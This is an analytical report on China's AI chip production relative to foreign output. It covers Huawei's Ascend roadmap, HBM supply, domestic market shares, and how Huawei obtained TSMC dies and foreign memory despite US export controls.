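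To estimate American production, IFP first projected Nvidia's revenue from data-centre processors at about $155 billion for the financial year ending in January 2026, or about 3.7 million chips at average prices. Nvidia was using 63 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, and almost every American AI chip goes through those lines, so IFP divided Nvidia's computing power by 0.63 to include Google, Amazon, AMD and the rest. It assumed that the combined computing power of all Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026. The result was American production equal to 6.89 million B300s.

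IFP converted two existing forecasts for Huawei into B300-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's forecast came to 62,000 and Bloomberg's to 160,000, or 0.9 and 2.3 percent of the American total. IFP took the average, 111,000, and added 50 percent for other Chinese designers, based on an estimate for 2025 by the research firm Bernstein. The result was 167,000, or 2.4 percent of the American total.

Counting chips would give a higher figure. IFP counts one B300 as about five 910Cs, so the two Huawei forecasts correspond to between 310,000 and 800,000 chips. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026, so Huawei would make 5 to 12 percent as many. He also estimated that Google would make about 3 million AI chips in 2025, and adding those to Nvidia's total lowers Huawei's figure to 3 to 8 percent. Fist was almost certainly comparing computing power, although Tobin's wording, "2 percent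 as many A.I. chips", suggests a count.

In its December report, IFP estimated that the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether AI companies used eight-bit or four-bit number formats on the newest chips. That estimate counts only the three quarters of American chips that IFP expected to stay in the United States. With the rest included, Chinese output is 1.5 to 3.6 percent of foreign output, so 2 percent is reasonable but a little towards the low end.

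Later estimates imply a slightly higher Chinese share. If Nvidia still accounts for 63 percent of foreign computing power, Epoch AI's figure of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia implies about 36 million for all foreign firms. Huawei's 880,000 would be 2.4 percent of that, and adding 50 percent to Huawei's figure for other Chinese designers gives 3.6 percent. This counts chips with foreign dies and memory as Chinese. A stricter definition would bring the share back below 2 percent.

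Some headlines changed the meaning of the figure. Techmeme, a site that collects technology news, summarised Tobin's article as saying that China would make "2% of global AI chips". Fist had compared China's output with that of foreign firms, not with the world total. If foreign firms make 100 units and China makes 2, China's share of the total is 2/102, or 1.96 percent. The mistake hardly matters at this size, but it would matter for a larger share, because a country that makes half as much as all others combined makes a third of the total.

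### The 70-fold gap in memory

Tobin wrote that companies outside China would make 70 times as much "memory storage capacity" as Chinese ones in 2026, which can't be right if taken literally. Chinese firms have about 5 percent of the DRAM market, so the rest of the world makes roughly 19 times as much. A 70-fold gap would mean a Chinese share of only 1.4 percent.

The figure does fit HBM. IFP took a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the world would ship 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. CXMT's expected 2.2 million stacks, at 24 gigabytes each, hold 0.42 billion gigabits. The gap is then

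$$\frac{30 - 0.42}{0.42} \approx 70$$

The match is close enough that this is very probably where Fist's number came from, though it remains an inference.

The ratio depends heavily on a single forecast for CXMT. If China made 7 million stacks of the same size, as AI Frontiers guessed, the gap would be 21-fold. The ratio can also change quickly from year to year when Chinese output is so small. IFP calculated a 3,090-fold gap for 2025 because CXMT was expected to make only 40,000 stacks.

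Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is similar, at 73-fold, but this is partly coincidence, because it compares Nvidia's supply of usable HBM, after production losses, with Huawei's supply from Chinese makers, rather than the world's output with China's. Epoch AI expects this gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028. Huawei's computing power from Chinese HBM would still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's that year, because Nvidia's chips would do far more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory.

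### How the estimates compare

| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | October 2025 | Huawei with all American designers | Computing power | 1–4% in 2025, 1–2% in 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis, converted by IFP | October 2025 | Huawei with all American designers | Computing power | 4% in 2025, 0.9% in 2026 |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | Huawei with Nvidia | Computing power | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
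| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | Huawei with Nvidia | Computing power | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| Fist, quoted by Tobin | February 2026 | Chinese firms with foreign firms | Not stated, probably computing power | 2% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei with Nvidia | Computing power | Under 4% in 2026, 6% at most |

McGuire's figures of 5, 4 and 2 percent, often quoted as a central forecast, come from his deliberately generous case, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His median case halves all three. In the generous case, Huawei would make 30 percent as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but they would have only 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. Huawei's share falls to 2 percent in 2027, even though its output doubles, because McGuire expects Nvidia to make 50 percent more chips that year and the chips to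 be much faster.

The six estimates in the table are not fully independent. Several use SemiAnalysis's figures for wafers or HBM, so an error in those figures would affect every estimate that uses them. McGuire and IFP were also arguing for tight export controls, and low Chinese output supported their case.

Some evidence is now available to check the forecasts against. The research firm IDC counted AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a post on an investment blog, gives IDC's figure for Huawei as 572,000 chips, citing Reuters. A blog is a weak source, but the number agrees with the market shares that other outlets took from the same IDC report.

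If the count is right, SemiAnalysis's forecast, the lowest, was too low. The forecast was 62,000 B300-equivalents for all of 2026, or about 310,000 910Cs, and Huawei passed that in six months, even allowing for the weaker 950s in its mix. McGuire's median case of a million chips also looks low, since Huawei would reach 1.14 million by shipping at the same rate for the rest of the year. To reach Epoch AI's 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 60 percent more in the second half than in the first, which is plausible because it planned to launch the 950DT late in the year.

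The forecasts for 2025 were also too low. In June 2025, McGuire reports, the American Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from that company alone. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of the year, according to IDC. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 over the full year, many of them with foreign parts it had stockpiled or smuggled. The Commerce Department's estimate may have been closer for chips made entirely in China, but it was a poor guide to how many Huawei could sell.

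### China's share of its own market

Chinese chips were gaining share in their home market while these analysts were estimating Chinese output at a few percent of foreign output. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Chinese chips had passed half of that market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls.

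Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Four Chinese designers (Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon) together shipped about 965,000 chips, or 48 percent of the total, according to figures in AdValorem. Including smaller Chinese firms would bring the domestic share above half.

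A large share at home is compatible with a tiny share of world output because the two have different denominators. If *D* is the number of Chinese chips, *M* the foreign chips that reach China and *F* all the foreign chips in the world, then, leaving exports aside,

$$\text{share of the home market} = \frac{D}{D+M} \qquad \text{share of world output} = \frac{D}{D+F}$$

American export controls and Chinese limits on imports both lower *M*, but neither stops Nvidia from selling its chips elsewhere. China's market was about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026. If Chinese designers supplied a little over half, they would make more than 2 million a year at that rate. If these chips average half an H100 each, the total is around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the 36 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for foreign firms. That average may be too high, since McGuire puts Cambricon's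 best chip at 80 percent of Nvidia's much older A100, or about a quarter of an H100.

Chinese companies' share of their home market can also rise without any increase in production. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000, so it shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. If it had shipped that many in the first half of 2026, and other companies had sold as many as they actually did, Huawei's share would have been about 23 percent instead of 28. Huawei did grow, by 86 percent according to AdValorem, but its gain in market share overstates that growth.

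IDC calculates market shares from the number of chips, but Nvidia's models for China vary widely in speed. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American rules, has about 15 percent of the H100's eight-bit speed, while the H200 matches the H100. If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were some mixture of the two, they were equivalent to between about 100,000 and 678,000 H100s. Huawei's 572,000 chips were probably equivalent to between 290,000 and 460,000 H100s, so Huawei may already have supplied more computing power than Nvidia, or considerably less.

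Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ServerNews. His claim conflicts with IDC's count for the first half of the year, although he could be right about later months or about revenue. Huawei conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

Forecasters expect the shift to continue. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who think Chinese designers will supply nearly all of the market. The domestic share could reach 90 percent without an increase in Chinese chip shipments. If every chip that IDC did not attribute to Nvidia were Chinese,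 Nvidia's half-year shipments would only have to fall from 678,000 to about 150,000.

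## Designing AI chips at Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance

Huawei could design a world-class AI chip before it lost access to the best factories. Its Ascend 910, made by TSMC, was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world in 2019, says Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. American rules then stopped TSMC from working for Huawei, whose engineers have since had to design chips that Chinese factories can make.

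### What a designer decides

A larger die holds more arithmetic units but is more likely to have a defect. Designers can put several smaller dies in one package instead, though the connections between them use power and space, and each extra die is another part that can fail.

Designers also decide which number formats the chip can handle. AI models store their numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles how many operations the same silicon can do and halves the data it has to move, but makes the results somewhat less accurate.

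The memory and the links to other chips connect at the edges of the logic die. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge length, so larger dies are harder to keep supplied with data.

Much of the improvement in Nvidia's chips comes from TSMC's newer processes. Its Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, uses one with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's best process in mass production has 113 million. Huawei therefore gets about half as many transistors in the same area and has to improve performance in other ways.

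### From the 910C to the 950

The 910C joins two of Huawei's earlier 910B processors in one package. It went into mass production in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Each of its two logic dies measures about 665 square millimetres, and many of the dies used in 910C chips reportedly came from TSMC.

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main design of 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, because it expected to depend much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. At a defect rate that leaves 47 percent of the 910C's larger dies working, about 64 percent of the 950's would work. SMIC would get more working silicon from each wafer, but each chip has 40 percent less silicon than the 910C. Its speed fell by nearly as much, from about 0.8 times that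 of an H100 for the 910C to 0.5 times for the 950.

This drop does not show in Huawei's advertised figures. Unlike the older 910C, the 950 has hardware for the eight-bit and four-bit floating-point formats that AI developers now use, so Huawei can advertise its four-bit speed of 2 petaFLOPS, a figure with no equivalent on the 910C.

Huawei also used some of the smaller dies' area to make the 950 easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips required programmers to apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The 950 can also run many separate threads of a program side by side, as Nvidia's chips do, which makes it easier to adapt software written for them. Its links to other chips run at 2 terabytes a second, about 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's, because Huawei plans to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them.

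### One version for prompts and one for answers

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR is for reading prompts (prefill), and the 950DT is for generating answers (decode) and for training.

During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a prompt together, so each piece of the model it fetches from memory is used for hundreds or thousands of tokens. During decode, each new token requires another pass through the model.

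The difference is easy to estimate. At four-bit precision, one byte holds two of the model's numbers, and each number takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes four operations per byte for each token. The 950PR can do 2 petaFLOPS and read 1.6 terabytes a second, so it needs

$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ trillion operations}}{1.6 \text{ trillion bytes}} = 1{,}250 \text{ operations per byte}$$

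to keep its logic busy. A prompt of a little over 300 tokens is enough. Generating one token for one user would occupy only 0.3 percent of the logic. Operators can serve many users at once to raise this, but each conversation adds data of its own that the chip has to read. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second and needs only 125 tokens at a time, which makes it much better for generating answers.

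This split lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a cheaper, HBM-like technology. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and its bandwidth is half that of the 910C's memory. CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 but very little HBM, which would also explain why Huawei launched the 950PR first and scheduled the 950DT for the end of the year.

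### The 950DT against Nvidia's chips

The 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at four-bit precision and about 4.5 times as fast at eight bits, but has only twice the memory bandwidth.

Huawei's 950DT compares better with Nvidia's B300 per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a buyer would get 3.4 times as much four-bit arithmetic per dollar from Nvidia and the same memory bandwidth per dollar from either company. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent because components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If $20,000 was the price before the increase, a 950DT now costs $32,000, and Nvidia would offer more than five times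 as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.6 times as much bandwidth.

Nvidia can't sell Blackwell chips directly to Chinese companies, so they can't choose the better deal. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. On paper, these would have the computing speed of about 80,000 H100s, but DeepSeek wants them for running its models, where bandwidth matters more than computing speed.

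### The claim of "almost two years"

Tobin's "almost two years" matches the date for the Ascend 960 in Huawei's 2025 roadmap. McGuire told ChinaTalk that China would not make a chip as good as the H100 before that date, and the 960's planned eight-bit speed is almost identical to the H100's.

AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that when Huawei brought the 960DT forward to early 2027, its rotating chairman, David Wang, also announced a 960PR for the third quarter of that year. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 and the 960 on the same process, so Huawei probably didn't have to wait for a new process.

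The table shows the revised plan. The figures for the 960 and later chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which relied on the technology site The Register. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the Ascend line, could not find where The Register got its figures for the 960DT, but they match those Huawei announced for the 960 in 2025, as listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

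| Chip | Launch | 8-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |
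| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |

If Huawei keeps to these dates, it will match Nvidia's older H100 and H200 in early 2027, about a year after Tobin's article rather than "almost two years." The 960DT would also have more memory bandwidth than the B300, Nvidia's best chip. But Huawei would not match the B300's arithmetic speed until 2028 at four-bit precision and 2029 at eight-bit, both later than "almost two years" implies.

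The 2028 date depends on a change in Huawei's plans. In 2025 Huawei promised that the 970 would reach 8 petaFLOPS at four bits and 4 at eight bits. It now plans 14 at four bits, an increase of 75 percent, and 3.6 at eight bits. This should help Huawei's customers more with running models than with training them, since IFP found that AI companies were not yet using the B300's extra four-bit speed for training.

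When Huawei matches Nvidia's H100, it will still be far behind Nvidia's newest chip, because Nvidia keeps releasing new ones. Epoch AI's figures imply about 36 petaFLOPS at four bits for Rubin, which was due in the second half of 2026, or 18 times the speed of a 950. The 960DT would halve that gap to ninefold, which is still wider than the gap between the 950 and the B300.

McGuire compared the two companies' roadmaps and expected an even larger gap in 2027, with Nvidia's best chip having 26 times the performance of Huawei's. That ratio now looks too high, because Huawei has brought its next chip forward and Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Rubin Ultra is 38 petaFLOPS, only 2.7 times the planned speed of Huawei's 970. But Nvidia also expects to ship its next generation, Feynman, in 2028.

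The gap has changed less when measured in years. Before the September announcement, Epoch AI forecast that Huawei's chips would trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. That forecast still looks about right under the new dates. Huawei would match the H100 more than four years after its release, and the B300 after about three years at four-bit precision and four years at eight-bit precision.

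Huawei may not be able to build what it has announced. Epoch AI expects the 970 to use an SMIC process with only 20 percent more transistors per square millimetre than the 950's. To do 3.6 times as much eight-bit arithmetic as the 950, the 970 would need about three times as much silicon, or six dies the size of the 950's, unless Huawei also raises the clock speed or improves the circuits. Packages that large are hard to make without having to discard many of them. Huawei did start mass production of the 950PR on schedule, so its launch dates are somewhat credible, but they don't show how many chips customers will be able to buy.

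### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's long-term plan for getting around SMIC's density limit is to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers divide a block of circuits between two dies and join the dies with hybrid bonding, which connects copper pads on one directly to pads on the other. HBM makers usually join their dies with solder bumps, but these are too large and too far apart for splitting a processor's circuits. With the denser connections, a signal can travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the die on a long wire. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the circuits that stop a signal slowing down over distance, so the chip can run faster on less power.

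Huawei is trying this first in its Kirin phone processors. It reports that the folded 2026 Kirin has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41 percent less power and reaches a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so the gain in density doesn't mean that SMIC can print smaller transistors. Two full layers would double the density, so the second layer probably covers only about half of the chip.

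The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of Kirin dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the Kirin stacks would work but only about 1 percent of the large ones. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, which gives its manufacturing partners practice before they attempt an Ascend.

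The Chinese manufacturer YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, although these run cooler and tolerate defects better than processors. American export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, which suggests that Chinese companies are preparing to use the technique widely. Huawei may need a third layer to reach its 2031 target of a density equal to that of a 1.4 nm process, but export controls cover some of the tools for adding one.

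Huawei also wants to stack memory on top of logic. Data could then enter across the whole face of the die instead of only at its edges, so bandwidth could grow as fast as the area for arithmetic.

LogicFolding may help Huawei a great deal after 2030, but it probably won't close the gap with Nvidia before then. Nvidia's Feynman will reportedly stack dies too, using TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI calculates that if Feynman has two such layers, it will have nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre as Huawei's 2028 Ascend chips.

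### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba and ByteDance buy huge numbers of AI chips and have good reasons to want their own. One is Huawei's price increase: if a 950DT cost $20,000 before, a 60 percent rise would add $1.9 billion to an order of 160,000 chips. Huawei also competes with Alibaba in cloud computing, so Alibaba would depend on a rival for its most important equipment. A company that develops its own AI models also knows what calculations they need and can leave other features out of the chip.

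Alibaba's design unit, T-Head, shipped about 265,000 AI chips in 2025, second among Chinese designers to Huawei's 812,000, according to IDC figures in *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In September 2025, Chinese state media said a new Alibaba chip could match Nvidia's H20 while using less energy, as the BBC's *How China is challenging Nvidia's AI chip dominance* reported. The H20 is a weakened chip, so matching its arithmetic speed would be a modest achievement, although its memory is fast. SMIC probably makes T-Head's current chips, the Zhenwu series, since McGuire says TSMC no longer makes Chinese AI chips.

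ByteDance is much further behind. In 2024 it was reportedly developing an AI chip with the American company Broadcom for TSMC to make. It is not among the leading suppliers in the IDC figures for 2025, or among the ten or so designers covered in TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026), and it still mainly buys chips from other companies. Wccftech, a hardware news site that often repeats rumours, reported that both ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order Huawei's 950PR. If so, even Alibaba can't get enough chips of its own design.

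### The other Chinese designers

Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin and the independent company Cambricon each shipped about 116,000 AI chips in 2025. Together with T-Head, they shipped roughly 500,000 that year and nearly 400,000 in the first half of 2026, so Huawei's closest Chinese competitors are growing quickly. All Chinese firms shipped about 1.65 million in 2025. Around 340,000 of those came from firms other than Huawei and these three, including Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Enflame and Iluvatar.

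MetaX may depend least on foreign factories. Ma reported that the company says its C600, made entirely with Chinese manufacturing processes, entered mass production in May 2026. The C600's successor, the C700, is still in development. Moore Threads has adapted its software to run models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which gives customers a reason to consider its chips.

### American design software

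Chinese designers also depend on foreign software. Nobody can place billions of transistors by hand, so engineers describe what a chip should do and use electronic design automation (EDA) programs to turn the description into a layout. Other EDA programs check that signals arrive on time and that the foundry can manufacture the layout. The dominant suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States.

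In May 2025 the American government told the three main vendors of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to stop selling to China. It lifted the ban about five weeks later. A short ban does little damage because engineers can keep using the software they already have. A long one would hurt more, since designers need updates for each new manufacturing process and help from the vendor when something goes wrong.

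Huawei has been under such a ban since 2019. In 2023 it said that it and its Chinese partners had developed their own tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. It has kept releasing chips on more advanced processes since then, so the lack of software has evidently not stopped it, though it may have slowed the work. LogicFolding will require more of the design tools, because they have to arrange one circuit across two dies and predict how heat and delays in each affect the other. Epoch AI lists design software among the areas where Huawei still needs significant advances to reach its 2031 target.

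## Foreign dies and memory inside Huawei's chips

Tobin wrote that Huawei's chips contained key components made by TSMC and Samsung. These were the logic dies and the HBM, the two hardest parts of an AI chip to make. Huawei acquired most of them through other companies in 2023 and 2024 and built chips from its stocks over the next two years. Those chips count toward the 2 percent, although no Chinese factory made their main parts.

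### What the teardowns found

The label on a chip usually names only the company that sells it. To find out who made the parts, engineers X-ray the package, remove the casing and photograph each die under a microscope. Memory makers generally mark their dies, but a foundry's customer may not want the foundry's name on its die, so engineers also cut through the die and measure its transistors and wiring with an electron microscope. TSMC and SMIC both make 7 nm chips, but their transistors differ slightly in shape and spacing, so a laboratory that has opened chips from both can tell them apart.

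TechInsights, a Canadian firm, found a TSMC die in Huawei's 910B in October 2024. The following August, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg reported the results in October in *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件* (2025). TSMC had made the logic dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

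TSMC said the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, and that it had since stopped making them. The match is plausible because each 910C contains two 910Bs. SK Hynix said it had ended all dealings with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business with companies on the American blacklist. All three statements could be true if the parts were old stock or had passed through other buyers.

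A few samples can't show how many 910Cs had foreign parts. The logic dies were probably a mix of foreign and Chinese ones, since SMIC was also making them in 2025. There is much less doubt that the memory was foreign, because Chinese factories made almost no HBM that year.

### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. In 2023 and 2024, however, it made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company allied with Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo ordered the dies as its own product and passed them to Huawei. The House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

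SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million dies. Government officials put the number at more than 2 million, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. If SemiAnalysis's count is right, TSMC received about $170 a die, or $340 for the two in a 910C.

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the 910B teardown and reported the matter to the American government. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. The government also imposed sanctions on Sophgo, but Huawei already had the dies by then.

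SemiAnalysis believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get other chips from TSMC, including the switches that connect Ascend chips to one another and a server processor made at 5 nm, which is a more advanced node than the Ascend's. If so, these purchases also helped Ascend production indirectly, because SMIC did not have to use its wafers for those parts.

### The penalty and the new rules

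The Japan Times (2025) reported in April, citing two unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, which would be $1 billion on sales of $500 million. The reported figure may be the legal maximum rather than a likely settlement.

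TSMC had not paid the penalty by February 2026. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, fined the toolmaker Applied Materials $252 million. BIS (2026) called this its second-highest penalty ever, after the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023. The House committee still described TSMC's penalty as "potential" in August.

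Seagate's fine was 27 percent of the value of the drives it had shipped to Huawei. BIS (2026) announced that the German company Bosch had agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over $72 million of shipments to Huawei, a rate of 50 percent. At those rates, TSMC would pay between about $140 million and $250 million.

Previously, a front company could get restricted chips by lying to a foundry about what they were and who would use them. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. A foundry needs a licence to export such a chip unless an exception applies, such as when the American government has approved the chip's designer.

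The rule's legal standing became unclear four months later, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That broader set of controls on worldwide AI exports had introduced one of the licence requirements that foundries were following. The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, thought TSMC and the others were still complying, but asked BIS to settle the question before there was another case like Sophgo's.

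In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption and gives foundries fewer ways to clear chips from unapproved designers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. TSMC then began halting some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That leaves most Chinese designers who use TSMC with its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and without HBM or advanced packaging.

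Taiwan's government has been slower to act. In October 2026 it was planning prison terms of up to five years for illicit exports to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*, but the plan targeted finished servers, not dies.

### The memory stockpile

Huawei's suppliers had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM. CSIS notes that the plan leaked in August 2024. BIS announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung had a reason to sell, since it had struggled for years to get its HBM approved for Nvidia's chips.

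According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung's Chinese customers then passed the memory on to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80 percent of it, but the actual share is uncertain.

More HBM reached China after the deadline. SemiAnalysis reported that two Asian distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, had supplied HBM attached to chips that didn't work, and it believed the trade stopped after its report. Epoch AI assumes that some smuggling continued. It treats unusually high revenue at the two distributors as sales of smuggled memory at $15 a gigabyte, a method it calls highly speculative.

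### How long the stocks could last

Each 910C uses two dies and eight memory stacks, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million chips, and 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million. Industry sources told CSIS that around 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which lowers these figures to about 1.1 million and 1.2 million.

Huawei used up most of this stock in two years. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B takes one die and four stacks. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years' output contained nearly 2 million dies and 7.9 million stacks, and Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies and 10.5 million stacks to make it. That would leave fewer than 300,000 TSMC dies if SMIC had supplied none, and one more for each die SMIC did supply.

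Epoch AI did a similar calculation for the memory. It gave Huawei 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, subtracted the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that it thinks used them, and assumed that 80 percent of packages worked. In millions of stacks, the remainder at the start of 2026 was

$$13 \times 0.8 - \frac{0.3 \times 4 + 0.61 \times 8}{0.8} = 10.4 - 7.6 = 2.8$$

With the same packaging losses, 2.8 million memory stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This figure depends on when Huawei began using the stockpile, and Epoch AI counts only chips made from late 2024 onwards. Subtracting all the chips that SemiAnalysis estimates were made in 2024 and 2025 would leave enough memory for fewer than 60,000 more.

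In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months and the foreign HBM by the end of that year. The memory seems to have lasted somewhat longer, since Epoch AI estimates that it runs out during 2026. Huawei doesn't publish its inventory, so this is hard to check. But the 950PR's lack of HBM and the later rise in the 950DT's price suggest that Huawei has little foreign memory left.

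SemiAnalysis also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That now looks wrong, given IDC's count of 572,000 in the first half alone. SemiAnalysis thought slower memory such as LPDDR was unsuitable for the leading models, but Huawei went ahead with the 950PR. Its prediction for Chinese HBM has held up better. SemiAnalysis thought CXMT's stacks would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI later estimated 240,000, including supply from XMC, a smaller Chinese maker.

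### Where the parts for 2026 come from

The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 by source of memory and lists the computing power of each group.

| Memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
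| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 430,000 chips in the second row are the 280,000 from the stockpile plus 150,000 that Huawei can make because smuggled memory spared some of the stock in 2025. About a third of the year's chips therefore use foreign HBM, and they account for more than 40 percent of the computing power. The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the figure for smuggling in 2026 is little better than a guess.

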